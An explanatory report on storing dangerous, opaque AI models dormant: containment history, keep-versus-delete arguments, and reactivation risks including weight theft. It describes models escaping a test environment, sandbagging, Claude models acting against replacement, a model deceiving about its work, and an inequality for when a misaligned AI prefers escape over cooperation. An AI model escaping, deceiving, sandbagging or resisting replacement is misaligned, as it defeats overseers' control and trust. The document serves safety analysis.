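# Can a sealed, opaque AI system be safely kept dormant?

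## What is a sealed, opaque, dormant AI system?

An AI system is sealed if its holder keeps it cut off from the outside world, opaque if nobody can work out its behaviour by examining its insides, and dormant if it is kept switched off but could still run. The idea of storing such a system belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. A developer or government might store a system that it thinks is too dangerous to use but does not want to destroy. Whether this is safe depends on what the system physically is, who guards it, what anyone can find out about it and how long it must be stored.

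The custodian is the party that physically holds such a system. An overseer is anyone with a claim to check the system or the custodian, such as a regulator, another state, an auditor, or conceivably another AI system.

### A file that does nothing until someone runs it

Developers store a model like Claude or GPT mainly as a very large file of numbers, called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that represent a model's knowledge. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. Training is the long and expensive process that sets the weights. Running the finished model is a separate process called inference.

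Inference takes software and chips as well as the file. The software loads the weights into the chips' memory and turns the user's text into numbers. The chips combine those numbers with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, which yields a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In an AI agent, another program reads the resulting text and carries out any commands in it, such as opening a web page or executing code. Without the software or the chips, none of this happens. The stored file has no clock and no running process, so it will be unchanged in ten years unless the disk decays.

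Ordinary use does not alter the weights either. Every run starts from the same file, and the model carries over from earlier runs only what the surrounding software has saved. But computers can copy that file perfectly. A company that serves a model to millions of people holds the weights on many machines, so switching the model off means stopping all those machines and then accounting for every copy.

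### Containment, isolation and dormancy

Writers on AI containment use its terms loosely. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) distinguishes containment from confinement. It defines containment as any measure that restricts an AI's ability to affect the rest of the world, to the point where the AI cannot gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Confinement is the part of containment that designers build into the AI's own hardware or software. Other AI systems and the rest of society can also help contain an AI.

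For a system in storage, the broad sense of containment is the useful one. It covers any measure that limits what an AI system can affect outside itself, whatever the system's aims. Isolation is a kind of containment that cuts the system's links to outside networks, storage media and people. Calling a system contained, isolated or confined does not mean it is safe. Barrett and Baum note that a disconnected AI still counts as confined even in circumstances where some researchers have argued that connecting it would be safer.

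A dormant system still exists and could run but is kept from running or acting. A system can be isolated without being dormant, like a model being tested in a disconnected laboratory, or dormant with little isolation, like a retired model stored on a company's ordinary servers. Activation is any end to dormancy, whether it is authorised, accidental, the result of someone stealing the file, or caused by the system itself.

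A model that the public cannot use may still be active. In July 2026 Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that two OpenAI models got out of the company's isolated environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The public had access to neither. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has acknowledged to the news site Axios that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

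### Three grades of dormancy

Dormancy comes in grades, and they differ in where the danger can come from.

A stored system is a file that nobody runs. Storing retired models this way is already routine. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026). A stored file cannot plan, persuade or break into anything, so all of the danger comes from the people or other AI systems that might copy, steal or start it.

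That danger is real because the safe behavior a developer trained into the model gives little protection once a stranger holds the weights. Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and WXXI News describes tools that strip the refusals from such "open-weight" models in as little as a few minutes. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models treated with one such technique in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. A dangerous frontier model would need far more hardware than the $400 laptop one security executive mentions in the same report, but its refusals would in principle be no harder to remove.

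An intermittently run system is one that the custodian starts rarely and briefly. In the comments on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, one person proposed restarting old models from time to time to better satisfy any wish they have to go on existing. Another commenter expected this to have most of the costs of running them full-time and few of the benefits, and the reply was that a monthly run would use a negligible amount of computing. For a dangerous model, the outputs matter much more than the cost of computing. People read them or machines execute them, so during a run the danger can come from the system itself as well as from the people around it. Between runs the system is a stored file again, and information passes from one run to the next through the custodian's records. If the software keeps notes that the model wrote, the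 next run can start with those notes.

An idle system is running but has no assigned task. This is nearly harmless for some set-ups, such as a chatbot loaded on a server, which performs no inference until a request arrives. An agent in a loop, however, keeps running without requests. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports an experiment on agents built on four commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and o3, with no external task. Each time an agent finished a response, the software immediately invoked it again with its full history of messages and thoughts. The agents also had a lasting store of memories and a way to message the operator. This was not quite a test of pure idleness, since the instructions told the agents that they "must proactively choose what to explore", which is a task of a sort. But it shows that an agent without an assignment can still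 compute, take notes and write to people, so the system itself can be a source of danger at any time, in addition to any danger from its surroundings.

### Opacity and secrecy

Calling an AI system opaque can mean that nobody is able to know what is in it, or that somebody will not let others look. This ambiguity came up early in the legal and social literature on algorithms. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which people apply them. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), discussing Burrell's paper, describes the third kind as a mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world, and the blogger admits to having conflated the three.

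From here on, "opacity" means that nobody, including a system's makers, can tell from its internals what it will do. "Secrecy" means that a custodian denies others the access they would need to examine the system. Technical illiteracy is a third obstacle to understanding a system, but it can be overcome by hiring an expert.

An open-weight model is opaque even though it is not secret. Moonshot, a Chinese company, has published the weights of its model Kimi K3, so anyone with enough disk space can inspect every number in it, but reading those numbers won't tell them how the model would respond to a request nobody has tried. A conventional program that a company rents to customers, such as a tax calculator of a few thousand lines, can be secret without being opaque. Its programmers can read the code and explain what each line does, while the customers may have no access to it.

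A custodian can end secrecy by granting access to the system or publishing the file, but it cannot choose to end opacity, because the science needed to understand the system is lacking. When a system is both secret and opaque, overseers who gain access may still be unable to tell whether it is dangerous, and a custodian who sincerely wants to reassure them may have no conclusive evidence to show.

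### The sealed model: a running example

The following case combines all of these conditions. Its first half follows a scenario from *On model weight preservation* (November 2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström's response to Anthropic's promise to keep old weights. He imagines that a later Claude model has been in public use for some time when somebody discovers that it has extremely dangerous capabilities, for example in building biological weapons, hacking or improving itself. The company has to shut the model down quickly.

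Such a discovery could come late because developers rely on tests before release, and Häggström has little confidence in those tests. A capable enough model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform below its ability during testing. Even without deception, he points out, users have kept finding new capabilities in models for months after release, at least since GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks the company should not keep the weights after such a discovery if the danger is severe enough.

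In the second half of the case, the developer keeps them anyway. Readers of the post suggested something similar. One proposed an offline, maximum-security facility where researchers could study the dangerous model for a time, perhaps with a set date for permanently deleting it. Another, replying to *On model weight preservation* on a discussion forum, compared such a facility to the isolated sites that hold the last vials of smallpox.

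The developer stops every running instance, erases the working copies and keeps a single encrypted copy on storage media with no network connection. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it, so restarting the model would require the media, the key, the software and many chips. Rival laboratories and foreign states know that the copy exists, but the developer does not let them examine it. The developer does not know the model well either, since it has already missed the dangerous capabilities once. In this report, "the sealed model" refers to this system. It begins as a stored system, but nearly everything the custodian might later want from it, such as a test, a repair or a demonstration for an inspector, would tend to turn it into an intermittently run one.

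Part of this has happened. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they had launched only three days earlier. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It disputed the danger, saying the demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor software flaws that were already public. On 30 June the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions and that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its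 Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Around 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure had regained access to Mythos a few days earlier.

The parallel is loose, because nobody sealed the model and an order about access leaves the weights in place. Still, a powerful model went offline within hours of a letter and returned in stages within three weeks, after talks between a company and a ministry.

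### From the confinement problem to the AI box

The idea of confining a program is much older than today's AI systems. Lampson (1973) gave it its first well-known formulation in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He described a customer who wants to use a service program that somebody else owns and may keep private, but who fears that the program will pass confidential data back to its owner. The confinement problem is to prevent the program, while it runs, from transmitting information to any program except the one that called it. Lampson observed that such leaks are nasty because, unlike wrong answers, they generally leave no evidence of the program's failure.

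Lampson first required that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Given that, preventing the program from calling any other program would be enough to confine it, a rule he named total isolation. He then dismissed the rule as "quite impractical", because almost any useful program depends on the computer's supervisor, now called the operating system, and even innocent-looking dealings with the supervisor can leak information. He instead required that anything a confined program calls be either confined or trusted. Before the supervisor could be trusted, its designers would have to list and block every possible leak, including "covert channels", which are side effects that nobody meant to carry information. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

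He wrote that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" on it when it runs. A dormant system, stored as a file, makes no calls, so it trivially satisfies total isolation, but it also does no work. Every difficulty in his note returns when somebody starts the program.

Lampson's customer distrusted the program's owner, but twenty years later Vinge (1993) distrusted the program itself. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he responded to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical confinement, examine their results and use those results safely. Vinge held that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He gave the example of being locked in your house with only a narrow data link to your masters outside, who think a million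 times more slowly than you do. He argued that, given years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

At Vinge's ratio, one hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. He chose the number to make the idea vivid, but a much smaller one would still support the argument. At a thousand to one, an eight-hour working day gives the prisoner eleven months. So even an AI system that runs only occasionally and briefly, by its custodian's clock, could have a long time to think. The argument applies only if the machine is running and somebody outside wants its advice, so it doesn't apply to a file that nobody executes.

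Vinge also considered building rules into the machine's mind. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

Later writers called the subject "boxing". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, ran an informal experiment to see whether a human gatekeeper could be persuaded to release an AI, and others proposed "oracles", AI systems that could only answer questions. By 2017, Babcock and colleagues were treating containment as a tool for testing AI systems, and they conceded that it was not a long-term solution. Nearly all of these writers assume that somebody wants the boxed machine to do something, even if only to take a test. A custodian who wants nothing from the machine for decades has an easier problem in that respect, but has to keep it contained for much longer.

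### What "safely" could mean

Suppose the custodian of the sealed model says that it is keeping the model safely. It could be making any of three claims.

"Dormant" could mean that nobody will ever activate the model. This is the strictest reading and the simplest to apply, because any run counts as a failure, even one the custodian authorised for good reasons. Under this reading, the custodian cannot test the model by running it or show an inspector how it behaves.

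The custodian could instead mean that the model will run only by legitimate decision. A restart caused by theft, accident or the model itself would then count as a failure, but a properly authorised restart would not. Fable 5 came back in this way, with the Commerce Department's permission. Legitimacy would be harder to settle for the sealed model, because a foreign state that sees the model as a threat to itself may not accept that the developer's government has the right to switch it on. This definition also doesn't cover what happens after the restart, so a properly appointed committee could follow every procedure and still start a catastrophe.

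Or the custodian could mean that the model would do no harm even if somebody activated it. That claim is about the model and the conditions in which it would run, and it would hold for every possible user only if the model were harmless in anybody's hands. Babcock and colleagues write that an AI would not need containing if it had learned what humans value and was corrigible, meaning that it did not resist correction or shutdown. They thought developers were very unlikely to achieve this on the first try. The sealed model's custodian starts from a worse position, because it already knows that the model has capabilities that could kill people and it cannot read the weights to see what else they contain.

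## Why would anyone keep a dangerous AI system instead of deleting it?

The custodian of the sealed model could erase its only copy in an afternoon, but storing it is cheap too. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on a blog about digital minds, reports estimates from three AI models of the cost of storing a single copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all less than $100 a year. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but the files are small. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Guards and a secure building would cost far more than the drive, but a government that feared the model could afford them. The decision therefore depends on what the weights are worth and what could go wrong while they exist.

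### Research and reversibility

The argument from research is that the developer should keep the weights until it understands how the danger arose. The developer missed the model's dangerous capabilities before release and does not know what in the training produced them. The same cause may affect its next model. Existing test results and written reports cover only the questions researchers have already asked, so keeping the weights would let them investigate new ones.

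Häggström opposes keeping severely dangerous models but calls the research argument for keeping ordinary retired ones "fairly uncontroversial". The argument is weaker for the sealed model, because most research on a model's behaviour involves running it. If the custodian forbids every run, the model could still be stolen, and researchers would lose most of the findings. The argument also no longer applies once the researchers have finished or given up.

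The argument from reversibility has no such end date. A custodian that keeps the weights can still erase them later, whereas erasure is permanent. Nobody knows how useful the model might become or how dangerous it will look beside later ones. When in doubt, people should prefer the choice they can undo, so the custodian should keep the weights. Anthropic reasons this way about its retired models and wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

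But keeping the model is the reversible choice only as long as security holds, and the critics doubt that it will. Once someone has stolen a copy, deleting the original doesn't undo the theft. A stolen copy of an old chatbot would do limited harm. If the model can help someone build a biological weapon, however, having it stolen would be much worse than losing some research by deleting it.

### What people might owe a stored system

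Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue for storage on moral grounds. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some AI systems may have interests that matter for their own sake.
2. People who restrict such a system to protect the public may owe it compensation, even if it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones its makers intended.
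3. The case for paying is strongest once the need for intense safety measures has passed, for instance because AI law enforcement can cope with dangerous systems.
4. Nobody can compensate a system that no longer exists.

Developers should therefore preserve copies of their most advanced systems. Bostrom and Shulman think spending about 0.1% of a system's running budget on this might be reasonable, though they offer all their propositions "very tentatively."

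This argument suits a dormant system better than the research argument does, because the system would not be run until the danger has passed. It also requires the longest storage, because nobody can say when that will be.

*Model weight preservation* doubts that a stored file keeps anyone alive. If people kept your DNA after your death and later used it to create humans who flourished, you would not expect to wake up as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for what you had suffered. Weights, unlike DNA, encode a model's psychology. The paper replies that a perfect double of you in a distant galaxy would share both your psychology and your genes, but you would not survive through that double.

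Whether storing a model's weights would preserve a being with interests depends on what that being would be. It might be a particular set of chips running the model, or a single conversation as it passes from one set of chips to another. A copy of the weights on another disk would preserve neither. The chatbots estimated that keeping all the hardware that runs a model would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much as storing one copy of the weights. The writer allows that storage could help on one view, which holds that a being survives in anything that shares its psychology because that being caused it to, as one copy of the weights gives rise to the next.

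Bostrom and Shulman would ideally like developers to save the weights and also the full state of each running instance when it ends, or enough information to reconstruct that state exactly. The sealed model's custodian saved much less, having stopped every instance in a hurry and kept one file.

### Giving systems a reason to cooperate

The incentive argument is mainly about systems that nobody has caught yet. Its proponent, in a discussion forum post, imagines a misaligned system that researchers are studying. The system can try to escape and risk discovery, or it can cooperate with work that will eventually expose it. If developers delete every misaligned system they find, cooperation ends in deletion, so even a poor chance of escape is better. If they store such systems and later reward the ones that cooperated, cooperation may be the better choice.

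Let U be what a successful escape is worth to the system, p its chance of success, r the worth of the promised reward and q the probability, by the system's own estimate, that people will pay up. Count deletion as zero, and suppose that developers delete any system they catch escaping. Cooperation is then the better choice when

q × r > p × U

If developers delete every dangerous system, such a system has no chance of being rewarded for cooperating, so any chance of escape is a better option for it. If it has a 10% chance of escaping and a 50% chance of being rewarded for cooperating, the reward has to be worth more than a fifth as much to it as a successful escape. That is easy to offer a system with modest goals, which might be nearly satisfied with running undisturbed on a few computers. A system that always wants more resources would require something like a fifth of everything, which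 nobody could offer.

The proponent lists four conditions that would all have to hold for the policy to help:

- Early misaligned systems have modest wants of this kind.
- They count being stopped, stored and resumed on other hardware as survival.
- People can detect escape attempts some of the time, but not always.
- People have no robust way to detect misalignment directly.

The last two conditions are needed because perfect detection would make the bargain unnecessary. If people caught every attempt, p would be zero, and if they could see misalignment directly, they would not need the system's help to find it. The proponent gives no figure but expects the joint probability to be fairly small. For example, four independent conditions at even odds would all hold one time in sixteen. The proponent still recommends storage, arguing that it costs almost nothing.

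That last step fails for a dangerous system, because the risks of keeping it matter more than the price of the disk. One reply to the proponent is that storing a copy makes escape easier. The system could build a helper that seizes control and then restores the original, which works only if the original is still on disk. Another AI system attempting a takeover could also win stored systems as allies by promising to revive them.

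The incentive argument also conflicts with the moral one. If people owe compensation to every system they restrict, they owe r even to a system that tries to escape and fails. A failed attempt is then worth q × r instead of nothing, p cancels out, and cooperation is better only when q × r > U. The promised reward, discounted for the chance that it never comes, would have to be worth more than a successful escape. Rewards can make cooperation the better choice only if developers give less to systems that resist.

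None of this quite fits the sealed model. Its developer discovered a dangerous capability, but the model may never have resisted anyone. Keeping it could still set a precedent. *Model weight preservation* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects future models to know how developers treated earlier ones and to base their expectations on that history. The paper also warns that the precedent would not reassure a system that sees stored weights the way people see stored DNA. It calls training the system to believe otherwise by bypassing its reasoning "brittle and unwise", because a highly intelligent system might see through the belief and would tend to regard the attempt as hostile.

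### What Anthropic has promised

The promise by Anthropic to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists dates from 4 November 2025. It also covers all models that the company puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gives four reasons, each of them a drawback of retiring models:

- Safety: in tests, some Claude models have been motivated to take misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.
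- Users: some people value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Research: there is still a lot to learn from past models.
- Welfare: "most speculatively", models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects.

Anthropic also promised to interview models when it deprecates them and to record their preferences. It did not promise to act on them. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were generally neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

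None of the four reasons concerns a model that is too dangerous to run, but the promise covers such a model because it covers every model the company releases. Anthropic words the commitment more cautiously in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. It will keep the weights "except in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them, and will try to find a way to preserve them even if the company ceases to exist. The only example is a legal one, so it is unclear whether a newly discovered ability to design weapons would count as an extreme case.

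Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full retirement process under the promise, did not go dormant. When Anthropic retired it in January 2026, the company kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Opus 3 had said in its interviews that it would like to share its "musings, insights, or creative works", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays planned for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because it had been the company's most aligned model when it came out, and it has not committed to doing the same for every later model. We can learn very little from this case about storing a dangerous model, because Opus 3 is well liked and still talks to customers. Anthropic has since retired several other models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4 in June,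 according to its *Model deprecations*, and the promise covers their weights as well.

OpenAI has made at least one smaller gesture. LatestLY reported that when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said goodbye to GPT-4 in 2025, he promised to keep that model's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians. His remark covered only GPT-4. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models, which suggests that the user knew of none. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* contrasted GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT on every plan by April 2026, with the models that Anthropic keeps in storage. But a company can remove a model from an app and still keep its weights, so the removal doesn't show that OpenAI refused to preserve GPT-4o. Mowshowitz, in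 *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, described Anthropic's steps as beyond anything he had seen. Such a promise doesn't apply to developers that publish their weights, like Moonshot, because other people hold copies whatever the company does.

### The case for erasing it

Häggström grants that Anthropic's four reasons make a considerable case for keeping ordinary models. He objects to keeping a dangerous one, such as the sealed model, because while the weights exist, an outsider could steal them, or the model or one of its "cousins" could copy them out. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, keeping the weights may be unacceptably reckless, and the company ought to break its promise to keep them. He thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

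A model might copy itself while it is still running, but it can't once it is a file on a disconnected disk, so this risk applies more to the hours around a shutdown than to the years afterwards. The risk that people or other AI systems will steal the sealed model or interfere with it lasts as long as the file exists.

*Model weight preservation* finds Häggström's worry "fairly compelling" but draws a milder conclusion. It argues that an absolute promise to keep every model is not credible, so a promise with safety provisos might be more believable, including to the AI systems it is meant to reassure. The provisos would raise q in the inequality above, but only for harmless systems. A dangerous system that read them would learn that the promise did not cover it, and dangerous systems are the ones whose cooperation matters most.

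Häggström rejects the incentive argument entirely. He argues that if people adopt a policy because the opposite policy might provoke an AI into dangerous behaviour, they should never have developed and deployed that AI. This is hard to fault as advice to a company deciding what to build, but it is less useful to a custodian who already has the AI stored on a disk.

A further objection is that storing the model doesn't make it less dangerous. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) discusses AI systems that have escaped human control and been contained, for instance by shutting down data centres or networks. If people lift the containment without neutralising the threat, they are back where they started. Indefinite containment would work, but he thinks people are unlikely to maintain it because they would be strongly tempted to restore the infrastructure. A sealed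 model's custodian faces less temptation, since nobody's electricity or internet depends on opening the vault. But after thirty years the model would be as capable as on the first day, and releasing it would be safer only if people could change the model or the world were better able to defend itself.

### Compromises

A reader commenting on Häggström's post suggested keeping the system in an offline facility and deleting it on a set date. This fits the research argument well, because researchers get a few years with the model and nobody can steal it after that. It doesn't satisfy the moral or incentive arguments, because the system is still deleted. It also depends on the custodian keeping to the date, and somebody will probably want to run one more experiment.

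In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, Mowshowitz worries about what happens if the company fails before the model is safe to release. He suggests arranging for others to take over the weights and hold them until then. Handing over a dangerous model would itself be risky, since it means moving or copying the weights.

Another proposal, from the forum discussion of the incentive argument, is to lock the file behind a calculation too large for today's computers but feasible for later ones. This would keep both thieves and the custodian out for a while. It would also prevent research in the meantime, and the lock's designers would have to guess how fast computers will improve. If they underestimated the pace, a thief with a copy might open it decades early.

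A commenter in the same discussion noted that if training is deterministic, developers could erase the weights, store only the algorithm and training set-up, and rebuild the model later. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. A thief who stole the algorithm and set-up would therefore need thousands of times more chips than one who stole the weights. The custodian would need just as many to rebuild the model, and a small difference in the data or software could produce a different one.

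### Why deletion is not a clean alternative

Erasing the weights might well leave that recipe behind, since the developer would still have its training data and code. It might also leave other copies of the weights. Barnett explains that developers train a frontier model using many instances of the weights on different chips and save numerous checkpoints, or snapshots. A developer with an honest and complete inventory could find and delete every copy, but Barnett argues that it could not prove to other states that it had. Even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would not prove it, because someone could have extracted a copy from the hardware without the logs recording it, and the developer itself would be best placed to do so. He calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

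Barnett therefore thinks that once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, the minimum response should be to monitor what the developer runs on its chips and watch for weights leaving the premises. This would still be necessary if the model were deleted. Even the monitoring might fail, since a copy could have left before it began. Barnett thinks it would be far less burdensome to avoid training such models, but the sealed model has already been trained.

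He gives a reason to expect less from deletion abroad, but not a reason to think that keeping the model is safer. A rival state that cannot verify that every copy was deleted also cannot verify that only one was kept. Actually deleting the model also removes a target for thieves, whether or not anyone believes it was deleted.

Deletion also loses some of its value with time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, matching the sealed model's capability would take about a hundredth of the original computing power after a little over four years. By then a thief might find it easier to train a similar model than to break into a vault. The same trend weakens the research argument for keeping the file, since researchers could also train a comparable model to study.

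### The keep-or-delete inequality

Let V be the value of keeping the model, after paying for storage and guards. Let P be the probability that someone or something activates it harmfully if the custodian keeps it, and D the probability that this happens even after deletion, through a copy that somebody missed or hid. Let C be the cost of the resulting harm, in the same units as V. Keeping the model is worthwhile if

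V > (P − D) × C

Suppose a harmful activation would kill ten million people. If keeping the model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, and very little research is worth that. If it adds only a one-in-a-million chance, the expected toll is ten deaths, and a study that made the next generation of models noticeably safer could easily justify keeping the model.

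The arguments from research, reversibility, moral claims and incentives all support a higher V. *Model weight preservation* supports a lower one, because it questions whether a file preserves anyone or reassures any system. Häggström accepts much of V for ordinary models, but holds that for a severely dangerous one C is so large that even a modest P may be too much. Barnett's argument concerns D. The developer may know that D is close to zero but cannot prove it. A rival state may suspect that D is nearly as large as P, and would then see little difference between a developer that deletes the model and one that keeps it.

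## How could a dormant AI system become active again?

A stored file can't restart itself, so something outside it must. The custodian may decide to use it, a thief may take a copy, another AI system may restore it, or staff may run it without realising what it is. Someone could also build an equivalent system without touching the file. The file would then stay dormant, but the danger that storing it was meant to prevent would exist anyway.

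### The custodian decides to use it

The custodian has the disk, the key, the software and probably the chips, so it can restart the sealed model by giving an order. The custodian may well want to, because the abilities that make a model dangerous often make it useful. A model that can design a pathogen might be the best available tool for designing a vaccine during an epidemic, and one that can break into foreign networks can also find weak points in a country's own networks.

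Barnett expects the capabilities of a catastrophically dangerous model to create strong incentives to develop it despite the risks, and the same incentives would apply to switching on one that already exists. He thinks they might be strongest for a model that can automate AI research, because its danger is less obvious than a weapon's. A war between the United States and China could strengthen them, since either side might hope for a decisive military advantage. He also expects people to disagree about how risky using the model would be. Those who wanted to keep it sealed would have to win that argument each time it came up over several decades.

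OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a mild example of how a model can be withheld from release without being dormant. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and in some of them had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. This suggests that a model can fall short of that bar and still be acceptable for use inside the company.

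Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had cancelled the release because the model didn't meet safety standards. The base model, the network from which developers make a finished product, was reportedly still going to be trained further. A model in training is not dormant, because it runs repeatedly on a great many chips.

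Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) did not report whether Astra was built on the same base model as the shelved one, so we can't conclude that OpenAI had re-released the shelved model under a new name. But OpenAI was clearly under commercial pressure, as it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and its rival Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems, and had only recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access.

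Jain complained, among other things, about how GPT-6.1 reported its work to the user. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own safety document, the GPT-6.2 models fail more often than the older GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles they ran into. This shows that a related fault was not enough to stop the next release. It doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards, because GPT-6.1's fault may have been much worse.

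Limits on who may use a capability can be short-lived too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported that OpenAI had let only vetted security teams use its most capable hacking model, on the grounds that general release was too risky. Two weeks later, it began selling models with comparable capabilities to anyone. The reversal was less complete than that account suggests, because OpenAI tightened the default limits on risky requests, and Infobae reports that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Still, the capability is in the weights that now serve ordinary customers, and OpenAI is relying on refusals and other safeguards to keep those customers from using it.

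The sealed model's developer would have a stronger reason to stick to its decision, because it found that the model could help kill people, but it would have to do so for much longer than seven weeks.

### Someone steals the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how AI companies could protect their weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts. It sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and skill, and defined a security level for each, which is the protection needed to stop attackers of that kind:

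- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professional criminals looking for easy targets.
- Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 should stop the routine operations of states with leading hacking agencies.
- Level 5 should stop those states' highest-priority operations.

Each category of attacker can do everything the categories below it can, so each security level has to include the protections of the lower levels. RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, not all of them digital. Eight were probably beyond attackers in the bottom three categories but feasible for states. The sealed model's custodian would have to guard against those eight too, because it knows that foreign governments are interested. Its guards would also have to watch their colleagues, because the experts generally agreed that insiders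 are a significant risk. The experts agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do, so the top two levels rest on the least certain judgements.

A dormant model is in one respect easier to protect than the frontier models RAND considered. RAND assumed that those models must be available online to customers, which limits how far a company can isolate them. The sealed model has no customers, so its custodian can keep it offline, in one place, with a handful of staff. But RAND also expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice, and size helps little if the whole file fits on one portable drive.

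The custodian's own government may also be a threat. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state working in secret, but it warns that a company's weights will be much harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

Developers do not seem to be near level 5, the top level. In 2024 RAND judged that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, describes state threats to AI laboratories as more than any company can deal with alone. If so, no developer can reach level 5 without a government's help. The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from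 stealing or sabotaging AI systems. Tamper-proof hardware for holding weights, which the sealed model's custodian would most want to buy, ranked eighth and still has to be designed and built. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from the recommendations, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for that reason.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, stated that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's weights by December 2025. That still appears to be true in late November 2026. But RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose leak was reported in January 2024. Both accounts can be right if the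 people who leaked the files had received them legitimately, because the leaks would then be breaches of trust rather than thefts.

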